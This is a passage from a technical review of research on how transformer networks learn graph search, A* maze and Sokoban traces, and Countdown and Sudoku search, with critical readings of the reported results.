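They also tested Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 make 24 through 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The network had to write the three equations without showing any failed attempts. Accuracy was 33.1% with next-token training and 54.8% when the network also predicted its next vector. Most calculation errors were in the last equation, where a network that had started badly wrote a false result to match the target. This resembles the path-star failure, because the early choices are the ones that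 need search. Here, however, ordinary multi-token training did nearly as well when it predicted far enough ahead, reaching 57.3% with eight steps, compared with 58.7% for the new method.

### Whether teacher forcing is the cause

These results show that changing the objective helps, but several findings suggest that the task is still learnable with teacher forcing. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved graphs with two and five arms after ordinary next-token training. The six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues also solved star graphs, although it learned only to predict the next node. GPT-2 Large failed when trained only on the first node, but it had 200,000 examples instead of 883 million, and it used a causal mask. Either difference could explain its failure.

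The amount and variety of training data matter. Teoh and colleagues point out that the Belief State Transformer did better in its original publication, where each training step used newly generated graphs and labels came from a pool of only 50. Their version of the task is harder because it uses a fixed training set and 100 labels.

The tree-solving network of Brinkmann and colleagues is an even more direct counterexample. Trained on next-token prediction, it learned to climb the tree from the goal, with fewer examples than the path-star networks had. The shape of the graphs probably explains the difference. A path through a tree can branch again near the goal, where the choice is easier. Teacher forcing doesn't remove these easier choices, so the network can learn short climbs first, as the training records of Maltoni and Ferrara suggest. In the path-star task, the only choice is at the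 centre, which is always the same distance from the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan make a weaker claim than others often attribute to them. They say that next-token training may only be less efficient than predicting several nodes at once, and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The evidence supports this weaker claim. Teacher forcing removes most of the guidance that later nodes could give, and whether the network still learns to search depends on the number of examples, the size of the model and the shape of the graphs.

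### Training graphs beyond a network's reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* examines a shortcut that does not depend on teacher forcing. The network receives an entire undirected graph as a matrix and predicts whether a path connects each pair of nodes. It outputs all the answers at once, so its input never includes earlier answers.

The study first trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 8%. The networks got nearly every new graph of the same kind completely right. They got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten nodes with every pair of nodes in a group linked.

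A lack of layers is not the reason, because two layers are enough for chains of this length. To show this, the study analyses a simplified transformer with no feed-forward part and no softmax. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix with 1s added along the diagonal, so that each node counts as linked to itself. An entry of $A^k$ is then positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ edges apart. The network starts with the matrices $I$ and $A$ side by side, $h_0 = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and each layer computes

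$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h W h^\top\right) h$$

and appends the result to $h$. Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $W$ is the learned weight matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $W$ is the identity, the first layer gives, apart from the factor $1/n$,

$$(I + A^2)\,[I, A] = [\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,].$$

The highest power has risen from 1 to 3. The state $h$ appears three times in the formula, so the highest power triples in every layer, as in the looped model of Yang and colleagues, and reaches $3^L$ after $L$ layers. Summing the parts of the final state then gives a positive score to every pair of nodes at most $3^L$ edges apart.

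Two nodes get a positive attention score in the first layer when they are neighbours or share a neighbour, so they are at most two edges apart. One node then copies the other's list of neighbours, which extends its reach to as many as three edges. In Saparov and colleagues' account, the reachable sets only double because a node copies from a node already in its own set.

The paper also proves that this limit is exact for networks with non-negative weights. When graphs are large enough, no such network with $L$ layers is correct on every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes, is $3^L + 1$. Either it wrongly treats two unconnected nodes in some graph as connected, or it cannot pass information further than $3^L$ edges. Trained networks matched this prediction, although their weights could be negative. Simplified networks were over 99% accurate up to a distance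 of 9 with two layers and 27 with three, but unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit.

### A rule based on node degree

The shortcut in this case is to count edges. Node labels carry no meaning, so the network should behave in the same way when they are permuted. The paper proves that, under this condition, the weights of each layer split into two parts. One part is built from the identity matrix $I$ and passes information only along edges, which produces the powers of $A$. The other is built from $J$, a matrix in which every entry is 1, and it passes information between all nodes regardless of edges. Combined with the graph it gives, for example,

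$$(AJA)_{ij} = d_i\, d_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, its number of links (counting the one to itself). This part therefore scores two nodes as connected if both have many links. On random graphs the rule often works, because well-linked nodes usually belong to the same large component. It fails on two separate groups of ten fully linked nodes. There every node has degree 10, so every pair scores 100, whether or not the two nodes are in the same group.

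The training graphs determine whether the search part or the degree rule dominates. At first both grow, because both help with pairs of nodes that are close together. After that, graphs with separate components weaken the degree rule, since it wrongly predicts that nodes in different components are connected. Pairs of connected nodes more than $3^L$ edges apart strengthen it, because the search part gives these pairs a score of zero and only the degree rule can reduce the network's error on them.

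Leaving graphs with too large a diameter out of the training data fixes this. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9 solved the two-chain graphs, on which the same network had failed after unrestricted training. It also did better on the fully linked groups. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm. In the simplified network, accuracy on the chains stayed perfect as long as the search part made up at least roughly 90% of the sum of the squared weights.

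Restricting the training graphs too much also caused failure. A one-layer network can handle distances of up to 3, but one trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 did not learn a solution that worked on longer chains. A three-layer network can handle distances of up to 27, and connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 edges apart, so by the argument about distance alone, three layers should learn the algorithm even from unrestricted training graphs. Yet the study reports that adding layers did not make the standard transformers generalise. It suggests that networks also need training graphs with distances at their limit. This is plausible but does not fully account for the failure, because a network with more layers than its task requires could still have learned to solve chains of nine edges.

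### Where the explanations differ

In both cases, the network could represent a search, but a rule that involves no searching removes most of the training error. The path-star failure shows up on any new graph, because the network has to choose an arm each time. The degree rule, however, passes ordinary tests, and its errors appear only on graphs chosen to break the link between degree and connectivity.

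Neither explanation covers the other case. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and failed on arms that need three look-ups, so a lack of reach cannot explain its failure. The connectivity network never receives the correct earlier answers, so teacher forcing cannot explain its failure. The remedy for the first failure is to change what the network receives or predicts during training, and the remedy for the second is to change which graphs it trains on.

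The advice to leave out graphs beyond the network's reach is consistent with the balanced distribution of Saparov and colleagues. That distribution made long searches common, but they needed a lookahead of at most 20, which six layers can cover by merging. Both studies support training on searches up to the limit of what the network can do. When a trained network fails on deep graphs, as in *The Depth Ceiling*, low accuracy could mean either that the graphs exceed its reach or that training never taught it to use that reach.

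Training a network on path-star graphs with arms of mixed length, while keeping teacher forcing, would help to separate the causes. If the network learned to find the first node on the long arms, the lack of short examples would have contributed more to the original problem than teacher forcing did.

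## Learning to reproduce and shorten A* search

The path-star networks were trained only on finished paths, so their training text contained no example of how to find the first node. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to write out a whole A* search before giving the path, and then trained them further to write shorter searches. They call the final model Searchformer.

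### The A* trace

A* sorts the nodes it has found into a frontier, which holds nodes it has not yet expanded, and a closed set, which holds those it has. In the search trace, a line starting with "create" adds a node to the frontier, and a line starting with "close" moves it to the closed set. Each line also gives the node's coordinates, the cost $g$ of reaching it and the estimated cost $h$ of getting from there to the goal. The letter c marks the two costs to distinguish them from coordinates. For mazes, $h$ is the Manhattan distance, which is the distance to the goal ignoring walls.

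Lehnert and colleagues give the example of a 3×3 maze with its start at (0, 2) and its goal at (1, 0). A wall at (1, 2) leaves the start with one open neighbour.

| Line of the trace | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | puts the start in the frontier |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | expands the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | finds the only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | expands it |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | finds one new neighbour |
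| create 1 1 c2 c1 | finds another |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | expands the first of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | finds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | expands the goal and stops |

The plan follows the trace: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). The trace has 45 tokens and the plan has 12. When A* chose between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both had $g + h = 3$, and both lie on a path of three moves. A* needs a rule to break ties like this, such as a fixed order of directions.

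Each line follows from the prompt and the lines before it. After a "close" line, the network has to find that node's neighbours, check them against the walls and skip any it has already reached by a path at least as short. To choose the next node to close, it has to compare $g + h$ across all nodes that have a "create" line but no "close" line. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier lines, so the network can practise these steps one at a time, whereas in the path-star task the correct earlier nodes let it avoid the search.

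### Mazes with and without traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained one group of networks on mazes with their traces and plans, and another on mazes with plans only. Each network has an encoder that processes the maze and a decoder that generates the answer. The networks had 15, 46 or 175 million parameters, with six, eight or nine encoder layers respectively and the same number of decoder layers. The mazes ranged from 10×10 to 30×30 squares, with walls on 30 to 50% of the squares.

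The scores depend heavily on which of two rules applies. Under the exact-match rule, an output counts as correct only if every token, including any trace, matches what an A* program with fixed tie-breaking would write. In the 3×3 maze, the path through (1, 1) would count as wrong although it is just as short. Under the any-optimal-64 rule, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 sampled outputs contains a shortest path, whatever the trace. A network with a 5% chance of finding a shortest path on each independent attempt would score about 96% under this rule.

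In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) list exact-match percentages from Lehnert and colleagues for networks trained on 100,000 mazes. They add a small network of their own, which they trained to predict randomly hidden tokens, without search traces. Kitouni and colleagues had used the same objective on star graphs.

| Training | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
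|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 15 million | 93.6 | 39.0 | 13.3 |
| Plan only | 175 million | 94.9 | 53.5 | 19.3 |
| Trace and plan | 175 million | 98.5 | 90.4 | 70.2 |
| Plan only, random hiding | 8 million | 98.5 | 95.2 | 85.5 |

Training on traces clearly helps on larger mazes, but so does a different training objective, which was used with a far smaller network. The last two rows are not quite comparable, because Nolte and colleagues' network only had to match the path, while Lehnert and colleagues counted a single wrong token in a long trace as a failure. The table may therefore understate how often the network trained on traces found the right path.

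Lehnert and colleagues write that their trace-trained networks produced sequences thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens on more than 90% of the test mazes. This percentage is also based on the exact-match rule, and the table shows that the claim does not hold for some combinations of maze size and amount of training data.

Under the any-optimal-64 rule, the gap at 30×30 is even larger for small networks. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.3% for a 15-million-parameter network trained on complete traces and 30.0% for one trained only on plans. Training on traces helps most when data are scarce. In Lehnert and colleagues' experiments, plan-only networks needed a large training set to match the weakest trace-trained ones. Extra parameters helped the trace-trained networks only when they had as few as 50,000 examples.

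### Shortening the traces in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a worker has to push boxes onto marked squares called docks, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each search node combines the positions of the worker and the boxes, so the search is much larger than in a maze. Lehnert and colleagues used 7×7 grids with two boxes and two docks. For $h$, they summed each box's Manhattan distance to its closest dock. Some traces reached almost 100,000 tokens, so they kept only sequences of up to 10,000. The results therefore provide little evidence about the puzzles that are hardest for A*.

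They then applied a procedure called search dynamics bootstrapping:

1. Run an A* program that breaks ties at random and expands neighbours in random order, and train a network on the traces. The network learns to write different traces for the same puzzle.
2. Sample 32 outputs from the network for each training puzzle.
3. Take the shortest output that ends in an optimal plan. If it is shorter than the puzzle's original training sequence, use it instead. Otherwise keep the original.
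4. Train the network for another 10,000 steps on the new data.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved network.

The table gives results, in per cent, for 200 new puzzles under the best-of-64 rules. For optimally solved puzzles, the last column gives the length of A*'s trace divided by that of the network's shortest trace, so values above 1 mean that the network's trace is shorter.

| Parameters | Training | Solved | Solved optimally | Length ratio |
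|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | Plan only | 90.3 | 86.8 | – |
| 46 million | A* traces | 92.5 | 90.8 | 0.92 |
| 46 million | Bootstrapping, round 1 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 1.06 |
| 46 million | Bootstrapping, round 2 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 1.18 |
| 46 million | Bootstrapping, round 3 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 1.34 |
| 175 million | Plan only | 95.7 | 90.0 | – |
| 175 million | A* traces | 95.2 | 93.2 | 0.93 |
| About 750 million | Plan only | 96.5 | 92.2 | – |

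The main reported result, 93.7% of puzzles solved optimally, comes from the third round. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came in the first round, and later rounds mainly shortened the traces. The reported error is 1.6 percentage points, and each of the 200 test puzzles changes the score by half a point. The final model is therefore not measurably more accurate than the 175-million-parameter network trained on A* traces, or even than the largest plan-only network, although it is much smaller than both. Traces also made less difference on these puzzles than in the large mazes.

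The other headline figure, "up to 26.8% fewer search steps", is measured in tokens and averaged over only the attempts that ended in an optimal plan. In the fewer than 5% of outputs where the model found a correct plan that was longer than necessary, its trace tended to be longer than A*'s.

Su and colleagues remeasured the bootstrapped models on 1,000 puzzles, averaging over all 64 outputs per puzzle. The network trained on complete A* traces wrote 3,600 tokens on average. After one, two and three rounds of bootstrapping, the average was 3,785, 3,507 and 3,283 tokens, a final saving of about 9%. This saving is relative to the network that imitates A*, while the reported saving is relative to A* itself, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the reported saving seems to depend on leaving out the unsuccessful outputs.

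### Whether Searchformer found a new way to search

Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer no longer imitates A* and has discovered a new way to solve the puzzles in fewer steps. They base this on trace lengths and plan quality. They did not train probes, patch activations or otherwise examine what the network computes, and several changes could produce shorter traces.

The least surprising explanation is selection for lucky tie-breaking. Randomised A* takes more steps on some runs than on others, and keeping the shortest of 32 outputs favours runs in which ties were broken well by chance. A network trained on those runs could learn which choice tends to work in which position, but its search would still be A*.

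Lucky tie-breaking can shorten an A* search only so far. With an estimate of this kind, A* has to expand every node whose $g + h$ is below the cost of the best plan, and tie-breaking only affects nodes whose $g + h$ equals that cost. In the 3×3 maze, $g + h$ is 3 at every node, which is also the cost of the best plan, so the number of nodes expanded depends entirely on tie-breaking. Puzzles in which boxes need long detours have many nodes below the cost of the best plan, and the number of these nodes is the minimum A* must expand. If Searchformer's traces regularly expanded fewer nodes than this minimum, it could not be running A* with the same estimate. Lehnert and colleagues do not report that count, or the result of training on the shortest of 32 runs of the A* program itself, which would show how much selection achieves alone.

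The network may also leave out lines. If we delete "create 1 1 c2 c1" from the 3×3 trace, the plan remains optimal and the trace is five tokens shorter. Bootstrapping would reward the deletion, because it checks only the plan and the length. Su and colleagues noticed that a network trained on complete traces wrote shorter ones that only sketched the search. Those traces were shorter because part of the work was not written down, and the search itself was no more efficient.

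The claim of discovery would be strongest if the network had learned a better estimate than the Manhattan distance. Its encoder reads the whole puzzle, so it could recognise that a box close to a dock is stuck and expand other nodes first. Comparing each "close" line with the nodes in the frontier at that point would help distinguish a learned estimate from tie-breaking or omitted steps. A network using a learned estimate would pass over nodes with a lower $g + h$, whereas one that only broke ties differently would not. Omitted steps would appear as missing lines. Without this comparison, the results show that bootstrapping shortens successful traces, but not how it does so.

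### Training on partly deleted traces

Su and colleagues made omission part of the training. Their model, Dualformer, has the same architecture as Searchformer and learns from A* traces with parts removed. There are four levels of deletion, shown here for the 3×3 maze:

| Level | What it removes | What remains of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all "close" lines | 5 lines, 25 tokens |
| 2 | also the costs | 5 lines, 15 tokens |
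| 3 | also 30% of the "create" lines, at random | 3 or 4 lines on average |
| 4 | the whole trace | nothing |

Each time an example comes up in training, the program draws a level at random. For mazes, it keeps the complete trace 45% of the time, applies levels 1 to 3 with equal probability, and removes the entire trace 5% of the time. After training, adding the word "create" to the prompt makes the model write a trace, and adding "plan" makes it skip the trace. With neither word, the model may do either, and it writes traces more often for larger mazes and mazes with more walls.

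Su and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of complete traces and plan-only examples, with no partially deleted traces. The table compares the percentage scores of 15-million-parameter networks on 30×30 mazes under the any-optimal-64 rule.

| Training text | With trace | Tokens in trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 93.3 | 1,538 | – |
| Plan only | – | – | 30.0 |
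| 90% complete traces, 10% plan only | 97.7 | 1,720 | 76.9 |
| Random deletion (Dualformer) | 97.6 | 854 | 80.0 |

Mixing in 10% plan-only examples thus produces nearly all of the gain in accuracy, although Su and colleagues write that Dualformer beats every mixture on all tasks. The clear benefit of partial deletion is that it halves the length of the trace. Most of the information in an A* trace, including the costs that determine which node A* expands next, is therefore unnecessary for finding a shortest path in one of 64 attempts.

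Dualformer's improvement without a trace is more surprising. Only one in 20 of its maze training examples lacked a trace, yet when it output a path directly, it did far better than the network trained only on examples without traces. Learning to write traces must have changed what Dualformer computes even when it doesn't write one. Similarly, training with inserted subgoals improved the models of Thankaraj and colleagues even when the models wrote no subgoal.

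Dualformer still does much worse on mazes with wall densities outside its training range. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20×20 mazes with 30 to 50% walls and tested it on 50 mazes at each of several densities. It found shortest paths in 97 to 100% of mazes within the training range, 68% of those with 60% walls, and none of those with 10 or 20% walls. The A* program works at any density, so the network had not learned the general algorithm. Su and colleagues suspect that it failed on the sparser mazes because their prompts were shorter, since fewer walls mean fewer tokens.

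### Correct plans after invalid traces

Lehnert and colleagues ignored the trace when they scored a plan under the any-optimal-64 rule. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that checks the trace line by line. It rejects a trace if any line creates a wall square, creates a square that is not next to the last closed one, or closes a node that is not in the frontier. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or that leads to a different path from the one in the plan. It does not require the network to expand the lowest-cost node first, so a valid trace describes a legal search but not necessarily A*.

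They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 squares. One set of mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and the other from Lehnert and colleagues' method of placing walls at random. In another experiment, they paired each maze with the trace of a different maze, followed by the correct plan for the original maze. The percentages below are for new mazes of the same type as in training, and any legal route to the goal counts as correct.

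| Trace in the training text | Wilson mazes: correct plans | Random walls: correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| From the same maze | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From another maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

With traces from the same maze, the checker accepted the traces behind 97.7% of correct plans on Wilson mazes and 81.1% on random-wall mazes. Nearly one in five correct plans on random-wall mazes followed a trace with at least one error. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct plans after invalid traces in Lehnert and colleagues' original model. A trace can be a thousand tokens or longer, and a single bad line invalidates it, so an invalid trace can still contain a largely correct search.

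The result for swapped traces is harder to reconcile with the idea that the trace guides the answer. The networks trained on them wrote no valid traces, so they must have found the path in some other way. Yet they did at least as well as the others and far better than the one without traces. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than what the traces mean. It is supported by a finding from Valmeekam and colleagues that swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping most or all of them restored it. Another possibility is that the extra tokens give the network more positions in which to compute, like the register tokens in the tree-solving network of Brinkmann and colleagues. Neither explanation has direct evidence from inside the networks.

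The swapped networks also don't show that the ordinary ones don't use their traces. The two kinds may solve the mazes differently, and on Wilson mazes almost every correct plan from the ordinary network matched the path its trace led to. Editing a trace halfway through and checking whether the plan changes accordingly would test whether the network derives its plan from the trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained their networks further with reinforcement learning to produce correct plans. On random-wall mazes, the rate of correct plans rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On Wilson mazes, validity stayed at about 98%. Bootstrapping selects outputs by both plan and length, so it could damage traces in the same way. This makes it more likely that Searchformer's savings come partly from omitted or illegal steps.

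The networks also did much worse on longer searches, whereas a program running A* would take more steps but still solve the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one network on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500.

These networks can also fail on easy problems. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) gave 100 grids with no obstacles to a network trained on Wilson mazes. It found a valid path in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Dualformer also failed on mazes with few walls. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

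The correlations that Valmeekam and colleagues report only partly support this. On new Wilson mazes, the problems ranked in almost the same order by the network's trace length as by A*'s, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02, but that network solved none of them, so the figure describes the length of failed attempts. A network trained on random-wall mazes solved between 20 and 62% of each of the five types of maze in the test, so it gives better evidence on whether search length increases with difficulty. Its rank correlation across all five types was 0.51, which suggests that harder problems do get longer searches, but that the relationship is loose.

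## Learning depth-first and mixed search from written traces

The A* traces came from a single algorithm, and the costs written in them determined which node to expand next. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a network on traces from twelve search strategies and left out the scores those strategies use to rank their options. The researchers wanted to know whether a network learns more from such searches, many of which end without a solution, than from correct solutions alone.

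### Search traces in Countdown

They used Countdown, the number puzzle on which Teoh and colleagues also tested their networks. The player has to combine four given numbers into a target between 10 and 100, using each number exactly once. Every step replaces two numbers with the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, so three steps leave a single number. The first step offers six pairs, the second three and the third one, with four operations each time. This gives

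$$(6 \cdot 4)(3 \cdot 4)(1 \cdot 4) = 1{,}152$$

complete sequences of steps.

A smaller puzzle shows what a trace contains. With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10 there are 48 sequences. Only three of them work, and all three simply add up the numbers. A depth-first search that tries other operations first could go like this (without divisions that leave a fraction):

| Numbers available | Step tried | Outcome |
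|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 and 10 remain |
| 3, 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 | dead end |
| 3, 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | dead end |
| 3, 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 | dead end, back to the start |
| 2, 3, 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 and 1 remain |
| 5, 1 | 5 + 1, 5 − 1, 5 × 1, 5 ÷ 1 | four dead ends, back to the start |
| 2, 3, 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 and 5 remain |
| 5, 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 | target reached |

The first step produces 10 but leaves the 3 unused. A network trained only on solutions would receive just 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

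The programs that wrote the training traces use one of two heuristics to decide which states look promising. For remaining numbers $n_i$ and target $T$, these are

$$h_{sum} = \Big|T - \sum_i n_i\Big|, \qquad h_{mult} = \min_{f}\Big|f - \sum_i n_i\Big|,$$

where $f$ runs over the factors of $T$. In the small puzzle, the state with 5 and 5 scores 0 on both, and the state with 3 and 10 scores 3 on both, so a guided search would try the sum first. Ten of the strategies are breadth-first. They keep between one and five of the best new states at each expansion, with either heuristic. The other two are depth-first and discard states whose score is too poor. This keeps most traces short enough for a network that can process 4,096 tokens, but it can also discard the branch with the solution. Only 57% of the 500,000 traces reach the target.

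Each trace lists the available numbers, the operations tried, the moves to other states and the comparison with the target. It omits the heuristic scores and the discarded states, so the network has to learn its own way of choosing which state to explore next.

### Accuracy, self-improvement and strategy

Gandhi and colleagues trained two networks of 250 million parameters from scratch, one on the traces and one on optimal solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. They then trained the first network further on its own output. An output counts as correct if it contains a correct path to the target, whatever else it contains. The last two columns give results for targets that occurred in training.

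| Training | Correct, known targets (%) | Correct, new targets (%) | States explored in correct traces | Arithmetic errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal solutions | 25.7 | – | – | – |
| Search traces | 51.3 | 49.0 | 75 | 2.2 |
| Search traces, then STaR | 55.6 | 53.3 | 66 | 1.9 |
| Search traces, then APA | 56.5 | 54.2 | 65 | 0.7 |

The network trained on traces was right twice as often as the one trained on solutions, although its training data contained only 285,000 solved puzzles. It came close to the average success rate of the programs it imitated, even though it also had to do the arithmetic, which is done for the programs. The comparison between the two networks is uneven, however, because the one trained on solutions makes only one attempt, while the other explores about 75 states before it finds an answer.

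STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) samples outputs for the training puzzles, keeps 100,000 correct ones and trains the original network on them. It then repeats this with the improved network. APA is a reinforcement learning method, which here rewarded outputs for being correct and short. Both methods raised accuracy by four to five points and shortened the successful searches.

The improved networks also solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles whose original trace had failed. These puzzles were not necessarily hard, because each trace came from one strategy, and another of the twelve might have solved the same puzzle. The networks solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the twelve strategies had solved.

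To find out which strategy the network used, Gandhi and colleagues compared its traces with those of each program. They measured the correlation between the sets of puzzles that the network and the program solved, and the overlap between their traces, which is the number of states that occur in both divided by the number in the trace with more states.

The overlap was highest for depth-first search with the sum heuristic, at 0.57, and lowest for breadth-first search with the same heuristic and five states kept, at 0.27. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the network does not mainly follow any one strategy. After further training, it visited more of the states typical of the factor heuristic. The APA version overlapped less with the programs in general, and they take this lower overlap as a possible sign of new strategies.

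The overlap measure cannot establish this, because it ignores the order in which states appear. It also penalises differences in length, so a search of 20 states that lies entirely within a search of 80 scores only 0.25. A moderate score could come from a mixture of strategies, an inaccurate copy of one strategy, or a new strategy.

### Backtracking against repeated attempts

A network that writes short solutions can make up for its low accuracy by trying many times. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested whether backtracking still does better when both approaches use the same amount of computation. In Countdown, they trained one network of 17 million parameters on traces of depth-first search with the sum heuristic. They trained another on the same traces cut to the successful path, using only the 57% of puzzles the search had solved. At test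 time, the first network wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The second wrote $n$ independent solutions, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

They measured computation in arithmetic operations. For a text of $T$ tokens, a network with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$ needs about

$$L\left(cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

operations, where $c$ is the fixed cost per token and layer. The second term grows with the square of the length, because each new token attends to all earlier ones. For the 17-million-parameter network, one text of 4,096 tokens therefore costs about 1.4 times as much as 16 texts of 256 tokens.

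In Countdown, repeated attempts beat backtracking at every level of computation, but in Sudoku the result was the opposite. Qin and colleagues used networks of 38 million parameters and hard boards, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The program that wrote the Sudoku traces fills in cells using seven common solving rules and guesses only when it can make no more progress with them. If a guess leads to a contradiction, the program returns to it and tries another digit.

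### Why the two games differ

Qin and colleagues' main explanation is the depth of the search. A Countdown solution has three steps, whereas a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 empty cells. An independent attempt succeeds only if every choice is right. If a network had an even chance of getting each of three choices right, one attempt in eight would succeed, and 20 attempts would include a correct one 93% of the time. With 20 such choices, only about one attempt in a million would succeed.

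Backtracking preserves the work done before a mistake. In one Sudoku trace from Qin and colleagues, the program fills five cells by rule and then makes three guesses. Both possible digits for the third guess lead to contradictions, so it returns to the second guess, changes a 3 to a 9 and solves the board. It does not redo the first five cells or the first guess.

They tested this explanation by changing the depth of each game. In stacked Countdown, the player combines four numbers to reach a fifth, then combines that one with three more to reach the final target. This doubles the number of steps while adding far fewer possibilities than eight free numbers would. The advantage of repeated attempts shrank considerably and in some cases reversed. In Sudoku, they filled in ten more cells per board, which reduced the advantage of backtracking for networks with 38 million parameters, but the result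 for those with 17 million was unclear. Depth appears to matter, but each test used only 200 puzzles, and the results don't show at what depth backtracking becomes the better choice.

The quality of the traces also differs between the games. The Countdown search fails on 43% of its puzzles, so a network that imitates it closely also fails on many of them. When Qin and colleagues increased the size of their networks from 3 to 144 million parameters, those trained on these traces did not improve, but those trained on solutions did. The Sudoku program solves about 98% of its boards, so networks that imitate it have plenty of room to improve, and both kinds of network did better on Sudoku as they grew.

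Mistake counts support the same conclusion. The backtracking network tended to make more mistakes before solving a puzzle when the depth-first program did too. The network trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts, and it solved a different set of puzzles for the same number of mistakes. Training the backtracking network on a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies raised its success rate only to about that of the mixture itself, and it still did not outperform repeated attempts.

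Removing part of the trace helped more. Qin and colleagues trained a network on depth-first traces without the last search step, so it had to look one step ahead without writing that step down. It solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the network trained on full traces, and roughly matched the result of repeated attempts. Their counts show that it failed on 19 of the 102 puzzles the full-trace network solved, although they describe its solved puzzles as including all 102.

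Reinforcement learning, without any new puzzles, raised the backtracking network's success rate on Countdown to nearly 70% at the largest budget, well above the 57% of the program it had imitated. After reinforcement learning, the network trained on solutions got just over 40% right on its first attempt, but its attempts had become so similar that further ones added little.

The success of repeated attempts in Countdown also depends on checking the answers. When Qin and colleagues took the most frequent of the $n$ solutions instead of accepting any correct one, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. A program can instantly check answers to Countdown and Sudoku puzzles, but not to every problem.

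### Guiding the search with known solutions

STaR can only learn from solutions that the network finds by itself. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) asked whether known solutions could improve the traces. They first took a network trained on Countdown traces and gave it the opening steps of an optimal solution. It solved 72.8% of puzzles when given one step and 92.1% when given two. But the network assigned low probability to traces that began this way, so the researchers worried that training on them would damage its ability to search.

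Moon and colleagues solved this by inserting the correct steps into failed searches. Suppose the network has explored the state with 3 and 10 in the small puzzle, then the state with 5 and 1, and found no solution. The procedure keeps the text about 3 and 10, replaces the step to 5 and 1 with 2 + 3 = 5, deletes everything after that and lets the network continue from 5 and 5. The correct step now follows a failed attempt, as it might in an ordinary trace. Puzzles with four numbers have two intermediate states on the optimal path, and the procedure inserts them one after the other if the search keeps failing. They then trained the network on the successful results and repeated the process three times.

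Choosing at random which failed step to replace worked best, by about two points. Replacing the last failed step keeps the most failed exploration and gives the most probable text, but often leaves too little of the 4,096-token limit for the rest of the search. Replacing the first leaves the most room but gives less probable text.

This guided training raised accuracy by about 13 points over the network trained only on traces, and reinforcement learning added about six more. The table gives the final results in per cent. The middle row is for networks that received an extra reward whenever they reached a state on the optimal path.

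| Training after the search traces | Known targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 65.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with extra reward | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Guided self-training, then reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 73.3 |

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, guided self-training uses the optimal solutions, so it should have some advantage. But the network with the extra reward used the same solutions and gained less than one point, so how the solutions are used in training also matters. The absolute percentages in the two studies are not comparable, because Moon and colleagues used a slightly different architecture from Gandhi and colleagues, and it did better from the start.

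### Depth-first search with two layers

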